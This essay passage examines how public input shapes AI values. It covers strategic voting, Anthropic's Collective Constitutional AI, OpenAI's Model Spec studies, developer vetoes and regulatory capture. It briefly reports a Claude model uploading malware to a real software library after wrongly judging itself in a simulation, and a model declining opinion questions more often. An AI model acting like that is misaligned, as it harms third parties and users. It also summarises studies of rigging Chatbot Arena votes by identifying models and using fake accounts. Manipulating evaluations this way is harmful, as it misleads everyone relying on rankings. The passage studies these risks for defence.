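One objection is that a single annotator has little influence and little reason to lie. In the 60/40 example, one liar reduces B's twenty-point lead by one point. Conitzer and Walsh observe that one voter can change a result only when it is close to a tie, and that changing it often takes a coalition. Most paid annotators also don't know how others have answered. They may have a stronger reason to please the developer that pays them, especially if it selects people whose judgements match its own.

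This reply is convincing for a large panel of paid annotators who don't know one another, but much weaker for small panels. If three of five members rank the options A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A, then B wins by 7 points to 6, and one member can force a tie by lying. When a single annotator labels each pair of responses, that person decides the label alone. Reweighting can have a similar effect, as in the earlier example where five of the fifty respondents carried half the total weight.

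The reply also fails when people coordinate, as the 21 liars do, or when one person controls many accounts. Strategyproof rules don't protect against multiple accounts. If someone adds fifty fake accounts to the hundred members, a random ballot gives that person a one-in-three chance of deciding the outcome. In the bluntness example, adding two accounts with answers of 8 moves the median from 5 to 7.

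Public voting sites show how few dishonest votes it could take to change a result. Chatbot Arena hides which models wrote the two responses until the user has voted, to stop users from favouring one. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that an attacker could still identify a chosen model with more than 95% accuracy. In simulations based on past votes, about 700 dishonest votes moved the second-ranked model into first place, although it had received about 20,000 votes. Moving the fifth-ranked model to first took about 3,100. The attacker also had to submit many more prompts than votes, because the chosen model appeared in only a small share of comparisons.

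*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) ran simulations with about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models and found that hundreds of new votes could improve a model's position. It also tested several defences and concluded that sites need stronger ones.

Both studies measured what an attacker could do rather than actual attacks. When the first one appeared, Chatbot Arena's operators knew of no attempt to manipulate its rankings. Tay is better evidence that people will coordinate to corrupt an AI, though those people wanted entertainment rather than a say in its values. A company whose sales depend on a ranking would have a stronger motive for manipulation than the pranksters or a typical annotator.

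### What an organiser can check

The most useful checks limit the number of accounts and how much each can do. Chatbot Arena already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and ways of detecting malicious users, and its developers were adding login requirements. For a consultation, inviting a random sample gives stronger protection than an open website, because a group can't simply send its supporters. The organiser can also assign comparisons at random and limit how many each person judges, so that nobody can concentrate on one topic. Login and identity checks may put off people who have good reasons to remain anonymous.

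Withholding running totals makes it harder to work out which lie would succeed. The organiser can still publish the voting rule in advance, as Mishra recommends, and release the full results afterwards.

The organiser can also test the rule itself by taking a set of honest answers, searching for false ones that would benefit a member or a group, and measuring the largest gain. Any gain found this way proves that the rule has a problem. Finding none doesn't prove that the rule is safe, because the search may have missed a profitable lie. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* warns of this in learned auction rules, where researchers use a similar test and a weak search can make a rule look safer than it is.

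Finding the liars from their answers is much harder. The 21 members who rank C above B give a consistent ranking that some people sincerely hold. Asking them the same question twice would not expose them, and removing everyone with unusual answers would silence honest minorities. Bursts of nearly identical answers from new accounts are better evidence, though a campaign by real members can look much the same.

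A safer approach is to report the smallest number of people who could have changed the result. For the hundred members, that number is 21. If an organiser finds that three people could have reversed a decision, they can collect more answers before training a model on that decision, without accusing anybody of lying.

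## Turning the group's answer into a model

Even when participants answer honestly and their answers are combined fairly, someone still has to turn the result into text or data that a training procedure can use. This involves many choices that no participant voted on. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published enough about a public exercise for outsiders to follow most of these choices. Anthropic's exercise led to a trained model, and OpenAI's led to changes in its published rules.

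### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

Anthropic ran Collective Constitutional AI in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. The 1,002 American participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on Polis, an online platform for collecting opinions. The team made its first choice before the vote, when it screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI because a trial without this filter had produced poor data. Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, citing a survey in which 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. The survey is weak support for that assumption, since the other 42% had not.

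The team also wrote 21 seed statements as examples of suitable contributions, taking seven of them from ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution. Huang and colleagues think the seeds made little difference, because 275 statements remained after moderation and only the earliest voters were especially likely to see the seeds. The final list gives some reason to doubt this. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* contains both constitutions, and the principle "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive" appears word for word in each. A seed about making the AI "as helpful to the user as possible" also reached the final list intact. Participants might have written the same things unprompted, but the seeds make it hard to interpret the overlap between the two constitutions, which the team estimated at roughly 50%.

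To choose among the 275 statements, the team sorted the participants into opinion groups. Software placed people who voted alike close together on a two-dimensional map and then divided the map into clusters, of which it found two. Each statement *s* received a score called group-aware consensus:

GAC(*s*) = *P*(agree | group A, *s*) × *P*(agree | group B, *s*),

where each factor is the estimated chance that a random person in that group agrees with the statement. A pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement does. Both groups count equally whatever their size, so a large group can't push through something that a small one rejects.

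Suppose the two groups are the sixty and the forty from the earlier example. If all forty and 70% of the sixty agree that the AI should set out both sides, the statement scores 0.70 (1.00 × 0.70), although 82 of the hundred members support it. A statement that 86% of each group accepts scores 0.74 (0.86 × 0.86). The statement "The AI should give its own view" scores zero if none of the forty agree.

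Huang and colleagues took statements from the top of the list until they reached their limit of 95 ideas. The resulting cut-off was 0.723, so the 86% statement would have passed and the one about setting out both sides would have failed. They set the limit because they wanted the two models to be comparable and worried that an unfamiliar length might disrupt a training procedure designed for Anthropic's text. Those are reasonable engineering motives, but they are unrelated to how many principles the public wanted.

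Chance probably decided some of the borderline cases. Each statement received at most about 139 votes on average. If those votes were split evenly between the groups, the score of a statement near the cut-off has a margin of error of about 0.10. The median score was 0.70, so many statements were within 0.10 of the cut-off.

Three people then merged similar statements by hand and settled their disagreements by consensus. Merging matters because constitutional AI draws principles from the list during training, so an idea that appears more often has more influence. Anthropic's own text used the word "harmless" six times. Even after merging, at least nine of the 75 public principles concern truthfulness or accuracy, and one concerns people with disabilities. Participants did not vote on that ratio, and the team did not weight principles by importance.

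Finally, the team reworded everything as an instruction for comparing two responses. One participant had written "Never sexually harass", which the moderators expanded into a full sentence. In the constitution, this became a principle favouring the response "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users". The absolute ban is now a comparison based on how users see the responses, so if both are bad, the principle favours the less bad one. The team tried to change as little as possible, but used comparisons because the training method works by comparing responses.

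### What changed in the model

The team trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. This makes the comparison clean but limits the public's influence. Both models learned helpfulness from the same annotators' judgements and were trained on the same harmful prompts, which the team had not adapted to the public's concerns, such as accessibility.

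The public and Anthropic models were about equally capable, scoring 72.3% and 72.4% on a test of general knowledge and language, and 85.6% and 85.2% on school mathematics. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including age, religion and disability. The difference was larger for disability, which Huang and colleagues suggest may be due to the accessibility principle. With only one model per constitution, it is hard to know how much the scores would vary between training runs, but lower bias in all nine categories is some evidence of a real difference.

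Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness between the models. The models differed by 22 Elo points on safety, which corresponds to the higher-rated model winning about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call the safety measure "harmlessness" in their text and "harmfulness" in their table, so it is unclear which model was safer.

Both models reflected liberal opinion better than conservative opinion, by about the same amount. The public model's answers to opinion polls matched those of every American political group less well than the other model's did, by 2 to 3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the public model declining to answer more often, probably because of the principles about impartiality. But it was more forthcoming about contested facts. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained the evidence, while the other model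 refused to answer. The researchers wrote such prompts to bring out differences, so the examples don't show how common the differences are.

### From rankings to rules at OpenAI

Before its 2025 study, OpenAI ran pilot studies of about the same size, and in February 2025 it credited them with some changes to its Model Spec. The 2025 study started from concrete responses, and OpenAI's researchers chose both the prompts and the responses. For each prompt, three of the four responses covered a range of plausible opinions about how best to respond, and the fourth came from GPT-4o. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all had to read English.

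The researchers used the Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model that applied the Spec, to connect rankings of four responses to rules. Its agreement with participants averaged 80% and was higher on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure reflects one model's interpretation of the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the Ranker's earlier training included data on human preferences, which probably affects how it interprets the rules. It could therefore agree with the participants for reasons unrelated to the Spec. Running the same model without the Spec would test this. A similar level of agreement would mean that the Spec contributed little.

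The researchers turned the disagreements into draft rules in two ways. In the automated procedure, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the rankings and explanations, proposed changes, and kept those that brought the Ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted a change, and a model then judged whether the participants' written reasons supported it. The researcher noticed that participants would want the AI to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated procedure missed. However, a researcher can read only a limited number of explanations, and the automated drafts depend on which model does the ranking.

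Internal reviewers then decided what to adopt. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), an AI vendor's summary of the study, gives the details of three proposals:

| Proposal | Decision | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that political content for a broad audience is acceptable whatever its subject, including a particular politician or party | Adopted | It clarified a rule that already allowed general persuasive content |
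| Allow more political content tailored to particular audiences | Not adopted | Risk of large-scale political targeting of individuals |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | It matched OpenAI's existing intentions but needed more research and product work |

LLMBase, a website that also summarised the study, gives the same account of the two that OpenAI did not adopt. In October 2025, less than two months after publishing the study, OpenAI said it would allow erotica for adults. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that OpenAI's chief executive defended the decision against critics. The company did not change its position on political targeting, and in June 2026 its rules for campaigns still prohibited individualised messages for distribution, even if a person reviewed them before sending.

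On these three proposals, the participants got what they wanted only where OpenAI already leaned towards their view. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the company may have been right each time. But they give little evidence that the participants' rankings changed OpenAI's mind.

### What developers have done since

Some of the public's work did reach a product. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights, drawn from the Collective Constitutional AI research. For its next major constitution, an 84-page document published in January 2026, Anthropic consulted more than a dozen outside reviewers, including a California judge and a Vatican official, according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026). Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor and one of the reviewers, noted that Anthropic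 openly says this is not a constitution "flowing from the governed".

Expert reviewers can examine 84 pages of reasoning more thoroughly than a thousand people voting on one-line statements. But they can't say what the public wants, and the company decides which of their comments to accept. Microsoft rejects the idea of AI welfare or legal personhood in the AI code of conduct it published in September 2026, while Anthropic says it is deeply uncertain about Claude's moral status. So the view built into a person's AI depends on whose product they use.

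OpenAI also keeps the final decision inside the company. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that any employee can propose a change to the Spec and that a broad set of internal stakeholders approves the final version. It credits public feedback with many changes. The public can persuade the people who decide through this feedback, but has no vote.

### The room that principles leave

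Suppose a developer adopted the public's constitution word for word, and a user asked the AI whether abortion should be legal. One of the 75 principles favours "balanced and objective information that reflects all sides", which suggests setting out both sides (B). Another favours a response that is open and honest and goes along with questions "without filter", which suggests that the AI should give its own view (A). A third favours the response that "most indicates a knowledge of boundaries", which could justify declining (C). So the participants' votes have not settled the question that divided the hundred members.

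*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl et al., 2025) calls this latitude alignment discretion. The idea comes from law, where judges and officials must use their own judgement when rules conflict or don't settle a case. In alignment, whoever judges which response is better has this discretion, whether a human annotator or a model. Buyl and colleagues warn that annotators may use their discretion arbitrarily, and that the trained model may not learn to use it as the annotators did. They measured discretion in datasets of safety judgements and found that models trained on the data developed their own ways of interpreting and applying the principles.

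The public model's behaviour on opinion polls may be an example. Participants had asked for balance, and the model declined to answer more often. But poll questions offer a fixed list of answers, so the model could not easily have presented both sides.

More detail reduces this discretion. Huang and colleagues left the trade-offs between principles to the model, whereas the Model Spec includes an order of priority for conflicting instructions and worked examples of difficult cases. But whoever writes the examples decides how those cases should be resolved, and OpenAI writes the examples in the Spec.

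### Members as principals, developers as agents

Economists call this a principal–agent problem. A principal depends on an agent whose work it can't fully observe and whose aims may differ from its own, as a homeowner who knows nothing about wiring depends on an electrician. Here the members are the principals and the developer is their agent, although they never hired it and most of them can't dismiss it.

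Suppose that departing from the members' wishes is worth *g* to a developer, that the members would notice with probability *q*, and that they could then impose a cost *s*. A developer that cared only about its own gain would depart whenever

*g* > *q* × *s*.

If members have an even chance of noticing a departure and can impose a cost of $10 million when they do, they deter any departure worth less than $5 million. They deter none if they can't notice departures or can't impose a cost.

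Participants in the two exercises could notice some departures. The table lists the developers' main choices and how far outsiders can check them.

| Choice | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting material | Seed statements | Prompts and responses | Most of it, since both teams published their data |
| Selection | Moderation and the 95-idea limit | Which disagreements to pursue | Anthropic's cut-off, by repeating the calculation |
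| Drafting | Merging and rewording | Proposed changes to the Spec | The wording, but not whether participants would accept it |
| Approval | No release decision, as this was research | Internal review | The outcome and brief reasons |
| Training | One experimental model | Later OpenAI models | The models' behaviour, but not how training produced it |

Participants had almost no way to penalise the developer for ignoring their answers. Users can move to another company, but a developer sets the rules there too, and people who don't use the AI don't have that option. Publicity gives participants some influence, since a company that invites the public to take part will look bad if it ignores the answers. Staff may also sincerely want to follow them. Huang and colleagues published their data and code so that others could criticise their choices, which a purely self-interested agent would have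 little reason to do. Still, participants have to rely on this goodwill, and it may not last when following their answers goes against the company's interests.

The developer has a similar problem with its model. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't fully follow the Spec, because training can lag behind the text, teach something unintended or fail to cover unusual cases. Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's in-house think tank, told the Harvard audience that he could not claim Claude always follows its constitution. The Harvard Gazette describes a case in which a Claude model wrongly concluded that it was working in a simulated internet and uploaded malware to a real software library. Such failures make it harder to hold the developer responsible, because when a member dislikes an AI's behavior, the other members may have asked for it, the developer may have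 overruled them, or the training may have failed.

### Why developers keep a veto

OpenAI's strongest reason for a veto is that participants judged responses one at a time. Someone might reasonably prefer a persuasive political message tailored to them without considering what happens when a campaign sends millions of such messages. Those messages would harm other voters, most of whom were not in the sample. Participants who supported erotica likewise did not have to weigh children's safety or emotional dependence. A thousand people's rankings would be a poor basis for overriding these concerns.

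The law is another good reason, because a survey can't authorise a company to break it, and the company will face the consequences if its model does. OpenAI's hard rules, which neither users nor outside developers can override, mostly concern catastrophic risks, physical harm, illegality and attempts to undermine its order of priority. Some requests are also impossible to carry out. Anthropic's team decided that this was true of the statement that the AI should report illegal activity.

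OpenAI's other reasons are harder to limit. Its stated goals for the Spec include keeping its "license to operate", and its reviewers considered product changes already under way. Almost any proposal OpenAI dislikes could threaten one or the other. As *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* points out, whoever controls the highest level of the Spec can change all the other rules, so even an adopted proposal lasts only as long as the company wants.

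A company can keep a veto for safety or legal reasons without having a veto over everything. The version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) published two months after the study separates hard rules from defaults that users or outside developers can change. A company could let the public decide some of the defaults, such as how an AI handles a contested political question, while keeping control of the rules on weapons.

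### What a binding process would need

A public decision would bind a developer only if the developer could not quietly change it before or after the vote. That requires at least the following:

- The organisers publish who may vote, how they will moderate statements and where the cut-off lies before voting begins.
- Participants vote on the final wording, with the existing rules as an alternative.
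- The result takes effect unless the developer objects on grounds listed in advance, such as law or serious harm, and somebody outside the company decides whether the objection is valid.
- Independent testers can examine the finished model and the records of its training.
- A developer that doesn't comply loses something valuable, such as a contract or a licence.

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a scheme for the United States that would meet some of these conditions. A council of 100 randomly selected citizens would receive three months of briefings and serve for two years. It would choose three constitutions, and AI companies would have to train their models on one of them to win federal contracts. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would evaluate how models trained on each constitution behave. Frazier expects that few companies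 would refuse and give up the contracts.

This would give the public's choice financial force and an outside check. But the council would only select from constitutions proposed by AI companies, by research organisations or through public petitions with at least 100,000 signatures. The companies would set much of the agenda if most of the serious candidates were theirs. Each company could also pick whichever of the three approved constitutions constrained it least.

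Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, argues for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. The assembly would consider how fast AI develops, but a similar one could also consider how models behave. Such a body would not depend on one government's purchasing power, but it would need another way to make developers comply, and governments control the most obvious ones, such as laws and licences.

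## How organised interests gain control of a collective choice

Suppose a developer lets its million users vote on whether its AI may favour sponsored products when somebody asks what to buy. Allowing this would cost each user $1 in worse purchases and earn five retailers $100,000 each, so users would lose twice as much in total as the retailers gained. The proposal could pass even if everybody voted honestly, because only the retailers have much reason to try to influence the decision.

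### Why most members stay uninformed

Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, treats political information as something people pay for with their time. Learning about a vote pays off only if

*p* × *G* > *C*,

where *G* is what a voter gains from the right result instead of the wrong one, *p* is the chance that their vote decides it, and *C* is the cost of learning enough to choose correctly.

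If a million other people vote and each is equally likely to go either way, they tie about 0.08% of the time. A user with $1 at stake then has reason to spend no more than about 0.08 cents' worth of time on the question, and a user with $1,000 at stake no more than about 80 cents' worth. A tie is most likely under these even odds. If each of the others has a 51% chance of voting yes, the chance of a tie is less than one in 10⁸⁰.

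Downs concludes that ignorance of politics is usually a rational response to having little influence, not a sign of apathy. Everyone might be better off if everyone were informed, but each person benefits from other people's knowledge without acquiring any. He gives four exceptions: people who enjoy politics, who expect a very close result, who want to sway other voters, or who want to lobby. An open consultation on an AI's constitution will therefore tend to attract enthusiasts and lobbyists.

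Ignorance also makes people easier to persuade. Downs points out that a persuader needs only a biased selection of true statements. Some persuaders also pose as representatives of the public, telling the government that people want a policy while telling people that the policy is good for them. The retailers could do this by funding a "shoppers' alliance" that praises personalised offers. The developer might suspect the alliance's motives, but could not rule out that it had real supporters or had won some over.

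### Why five firms organise and a million users do not

Even if all users understood the rule, they would still have trouble acting together against it. Suppose a $50,000 campaign would defeat it. If the users split the cost equally, each would pay 5 cents to save $1. But a user who pays nothing also saves the dollar if the campaign succeeds, and one person's 5 cents barely changes the chance of that.

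Olson (1965) argues in *The Logic of Collective Action* that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not contribute to a common goal, even one they all agree on, unless they are coerced or receive a separate benefit reserved for contributors. In a small group, one member may gain enough to pay for the goal alone. If getting the sponsored-products rule passed costs $50,000, a single retailer could pay the whole bill and still come out $50,000 ahead. The other four would each get their $100,000 for nothing, so small groups have free riders too, and often spend less than would be best for them as a group.

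Olson uses this to explain why American business had so many lobbies. Of 421 trade associations in the metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members. Large groups sometimes organise too, usually because their association also sells something useful. The American Medical Association published journals and provided other scientific services to doctors, and also lobbied for them. If a constitution has a clause on medical advice, doctors are therefore more likely than patients to have an organisation that responds to it.

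Business doesn't always win. Olson observes that business as a whole is a large group with a free-rider problem of its own. The National Association of Manufacturers spent as much as $5.5 million a year on politics and still failed to stop measures it opposed. On broad questions, businesses also face opposition from unions and other large organisations. So AI companies and their customers should find it easier to influence a narrow clause than to decide whether the public has a say at all. In a constitution, the most likely targets are therefore definitions and exceptions. An exception for "clearly labelled commercial content" could be worth more to the retailers than defeating the principle it qualifies.

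### Rent-seeking and the capture of regulators

Gordon Tullock argued in 1967 that the damage from such favours includes what people spend competing for them. Economists call this rent-seeking: using resources to obtain a transfer from others instead of producing something. In a model he published later, each firm's chance of winning a prize equals its share of total spending. A firm that spends *x* while its rivals spend *Y* on a prize worth *V* expects to gain

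*V* × *x*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*.

Spending another dollar stops paying when *VY*/(*x* + *Y*)² = 1. With *n* identical firms, total spending is then *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*.

Public procurement creates prizes of this kind. If five firms competed for a chatbot contract worth $500,000 in profit, each would spend $80,000 trying to win it, or $400,000 in total. Some of that might go into better chatbots, but money spent getting the tender worded to suit one firm's product is wasted. Frazier's plan to give federal contracts only to companies that train on an approved constitution would make the choice of constitutions a prize too. Companies would have reason to spend heavily on petitions and on briefing the citizens' council.

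In *Regulating AI*, Callander (2025) expects rent-seeking to affect the technology itself. The first firms in a market are the first to gain political influence, and can lobby for standards that favour their own methods. Later firms copy those methods to avoid becoming a target. For example, a law requiring every AI to follow a written constitution would suit developers that already train on one, and might exclude a better method that nobody has tried.

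Regulators can also come to serve the firms they regulate. Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) argues that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. He expected any industry with enough power to seek control over the entry of new firms, often in preference to cash subsidies, which attract new firms that then share the money. By his account, American oil import quotas cost consumers $5 billion a year, although the industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. For AI, a comparable barrier would be a licence that required tests only the largest developers could afford.

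Stigler's statistical evidence gives his thesis only limited support. He found that in the early 1930s, American states set looser weight limits for trucks where farmers owned many trucks and where railways mostly carried freight long distances, and so faced less competition from trucks. But limits were also looser where roads were better, as they would be if regulators were serving the public. In his study of when states began licensing 11 occupations, only nine of 22 estimated effects were statistically significant, though all nine were in the direction he predicted.

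Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, though it became closely identified with the idea, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. An essay in the online magazine ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's five main weaknesses. The economist Sam Peltzman defends a less absolute version of Stigler's argument, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). He says that rules can improve safety on balance and still favour large firms. Proving a new drug safe and effective is expensive, and established companies can afford it more easily than small ones. Similarly, an AI safety rule might protect the public while shutting out small developers, so a rule is not necessarily bad because large firms profit from it.

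### Moral campaigners and firms that profit

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, described in 1983 how such rules win support. Baptists in the American South backed bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from the same bans because their legal competitors had to close. The two groups did not need to cooperate or even speak to each other. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the bans, which the bootleggers could not offer.

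The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours private governance of AI, applies this theory to AI safety laws, with safety advocates as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers, since the costs of complying fall most heavily on small firms. It accepts that many advocates are sincere, but it describes incentives and gives no example of an AI law that such a coalition produced. The theory applies equally well to opponents of these laws, where people who sincerely value free speech or innovation may oppose the same rules as companies that want to avoid the expense.

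The theory is most useful for examining the form a rule takes. Suppose child-safety groups want an AI to be more careful with teenagers, and a firm that sells age checks supports them. The firm's motive does not weaken the case for protecting teenagers. But if the proposed rule requires age checks, the people writing it should ask whether a different rule, such as more careful answers about self-harm for everyone, would protect teenagers just as well.

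### How large a majority to require

One defence against organised interests is to require more than a bare majority. Buchanan and Tullock analyse how large a majority to require in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. They consider two kinds of cost to an individual member. One kind, external costs, is what the member loses when others make decisions against the member's interests. These costs fall as the required majority rises and reach zero under unanimity, because the member can then veto anything harmful.

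Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise slowly at first, since a group can replace anyone who demands too much. Near unanimity they rise steeply, because nearly everybody's consent is essential and each person can hold out for a better deal. If *k* members must agree, the best rule minimises

external costs(*k*) + decision costs(*k*).

This example uses the hundred members and invented costs. On a routine question, such as how formal the AI should be, the external costs are 100 − *k*. On a grave question, such as whether it should report users to the police, they are four times as high. Decision costs are 10*k*/(101 − *k*) for both.

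| Members who must agree | Decision costs | Total, routine question | Total, grave question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 10 | 59 | 206 |
| 69 | 22 | **53** | 146 |
| 85 | 53 | 68 | **113** |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The best requirement is 69 members for the routine question and 85 for the grave one. With other costs it could be 40 or 95. Buchanan and Tullock found nothing special about a 51% majority in their analysis, and they concluded that a group should use different rules for different kinds of decision.

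Buchanan and Tullock assume that people choose the voting rule before they know which side they will be on, but the retailers in the example already know. They acknowledge that their analysis also has little relevance where society divides into lasting camps and one dominates from the start. The sixty members have no reason to accept a rule that requires 69 votes if they always outvote the forty.

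An AI also needs a rule to follow while its members argue. If they can't agree on a change, the developer's existing rule stays in force, and with 69 votes required, any 32 members can keep it there. A large majority requirement makes it harder for the retailers to introduce the sponsored-products rule, but also harder for users to remove that rule if the developer has already adopted it. Requiring the same large majority to keep a contested rule as to introduce it would avoid this bias towards the existing rule, provided the group has agreed on a neutral fallback.

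### How well the predictions hold up

Gary Becker argued in 1983 that competition between pressure groups limits wasteful favours. In the example, users lose $2 for every $1 the retailers gain, so they should be willing to pay up to twice as much to stop the rule. If both sides organised equally well, the rule would fail. But Becker's model allows some groups to control free riding better than others, and five firms probably have more than a two-to-one advantage in doing so over a million strangers.

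Competition works better when the people who lose are organised too. Stigler found that states with more livestock relative to their rural population licensed vets later, which fits the idea that livestock farmers, the vets' main customers, resisted licensing. Users might get similar help from retailers who expect to lose sales to the five sponsors, but they could not count on it if the rule benefited every retailer.

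Donald Wittman argued in 1989 that economists had exaggerated the harm from voter ignorance, because political rivals have reason to expose bad deals and uninformed voters' mistakes may cancel out. But mistakes cancel out only if nobody is pushing them in one direction. Suppose 990,000 users vote by tossing a coin and 10,000 who understand the sponsored-products rule all vote against it. The rule will almost certainly fail, because the coin-tossers rarely produce a majority of more than 2,000 or 3,000 either way. If advertising persuades 51% of the uninformed users to vote for the rule, however, their majority of 19,800 outweighs the 10,000 informed votes and the rule passes.

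People can also use shortcuts to make up for ignorance, such as following an organisation they trust. *When Ignorance Isn't Bliss* argues that these shortcuts do not solve the problem and sometimes make it worse, for example if the trusted organisation is a fake shoppers' alliance.

A different objection is that people care about more than their own gain. Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources, notes that Olson's argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis". In laboratory experiments, people typically give around half their money to a common fund at first. Their contributions fall over repeated rounds but usually stay above zero. Turnout in large elections is further evidence for this objection.

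Olson said that his theory was not very useful for religious and philanthropic groups. This significantly limits its application here, because many disputes about an AI's values are moral or religious. Thousands of people may respond to a clause on abortion without expecting any personal benefit. Such responses make domination by firms less likely, but the people who respond may still hold stronger views than most members.

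It is also hard to tell whether an organisation has captured a decision or given good advice. Developers know things about their models that outsiders do not, and Callander notes that lobbying can reveal some of this information. Suppose a company warns that a proposed clause would make its AI refuse ordinary medical questions, and the drafters change the clause. The records would look the same whether the warning was accurate or misleading.

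Such a warning is less informative the more likely the company was to give it even if the problem weren't real. If the company would warn the drafters 90% of the time when the problem is real and 60% of the time when it isn't, a drafter who was 50% confident that the problem exists should be only 60% confident after the warning. A test on the actual model would be far more informative, as would a similar warning from a company that stood to gain from the clause.

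### Safeguards against capture

**Random selection.** Choosing a small panel by lot keeps out organised supporters and also gives participants more reason to learn about the question. On a panel of 101 people, each person has about an 8% chance of breaking a tie if the others are equally likely to vote either way. That is about a hundred times the chance in a vote of a million people. Someone with $1,000 at stake has reason to spend up to $80 worth of time on the question, compared with 80 cents' worth in the larger vote.

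However, a small panel is easier to target. If the retailers spent all of their $500,000 gain on persuasion, they would have nearly $10,000 for each of the 51 panellists they needed, but only about $1 for each voter in a majority of a million. They would not have to bribe anyone if they could influence who briefs the panel. Panellists should therefore hear from opposing experts and be able to call their own witnesses.

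Rotating decision-makers through short terms gives lobbyists less time to build relationships with them. But it also makes newcomers depend more on permanent staff and industry experts, and decision-makers soon start thinking about their next job. Stigler thought it pointless to preach to regulators who served the industry. He argued for changing their political support and rewarding them for something other than their services to the industry. Rotation would probably work better if decision-makers were banned from working for affected firms for some years after their terms.

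Organisers can publish who proposed each change to a draft and who paid for the proposer's work. Most members will not read this, for the reasons Downs gave, but a few journalists or rival firms may be enough to expose a fake alliance. Disclosure takes little effort and discourages the most embarrassing deals. It can show that a firm asked for a change, but not whether the change was a good idea.

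**General rules.** In his essay for Econlib, Munger suggests that constitutional rules could limit special privileges and require laws to apply generally. For example, a ban on all paid recommendations gives five retailers less to lobby for than one with exceptions. But general rules can still burden some firms more than others, as drug testing does.

Callander describes a race between policymakers, who need time to learn how to regulate AI, and an industry that gains political power as it grows. He suggests giving authority over AI to a single agency early on, preferably a new one, so that firms can't seek out the most sympathetic regulator. He acknowledges that the industry could capture this agency too, and lobbyists would have only one agency to target.

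**Competing providers.** In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that governments authorise several private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers that opted in would be protected from some lawsuits over users' misuse of their models. Ball's main concern is serious physical harm and loss of property, but competing bodies could also certify that a model follows its members' decisions.

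The R Street Institute argues that having several certifiers reduces the risk of capture, and that a careless certifier would lose its credibility and its customers. It cites credit-rating agencies as private firms that already do similar work. But before the 2008 financial crisis, those agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed, and the companies issuing the securities chose and paid them. Developers that choose their own certifier would have the same reason to prefer a lenient one. Ball's plan includes government oversight and safeguards against a race to the bottom. A simpler protection would be for someone other than the developer to assign the certifier.

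## The record of organised influence on AI rules and AI behaviour

Olson and Stigler explained why a few organised firms can beat a large public, but successful lobbying is not always regulatory capture. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts a policy as capture only if it goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. For an AI that is supposed to reflect its members, the first condition becomes that the policy departs from what the members want.

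In the sponsored-products example, if most users accept paid recommendations because these keep the AI free, the retailers' lobbying is influence without capture. If most users object, but the developer had decided to allow paid recommendations before any retailer asked, the users have lost but the retailers did not cause it. Showing capture therefore requires evidence of what the users wanted and some idea of what the developer would have done without the pressure.

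The public interest is harder to measure than what people want. When Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve, the experts named 14 different goals, and only preventing harm came up in more than half the interviews.

### Channels of influence named by policy experts

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly in the United States. They showed the interviewees a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

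| Channel | What it involves | Interviews naming it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings, dinners and other direct lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding research, or supplying the computing power it needs | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Policymakers deferring to prominent executives and engineers | 7 |
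| Media capture | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, speaking invitations | 4 |

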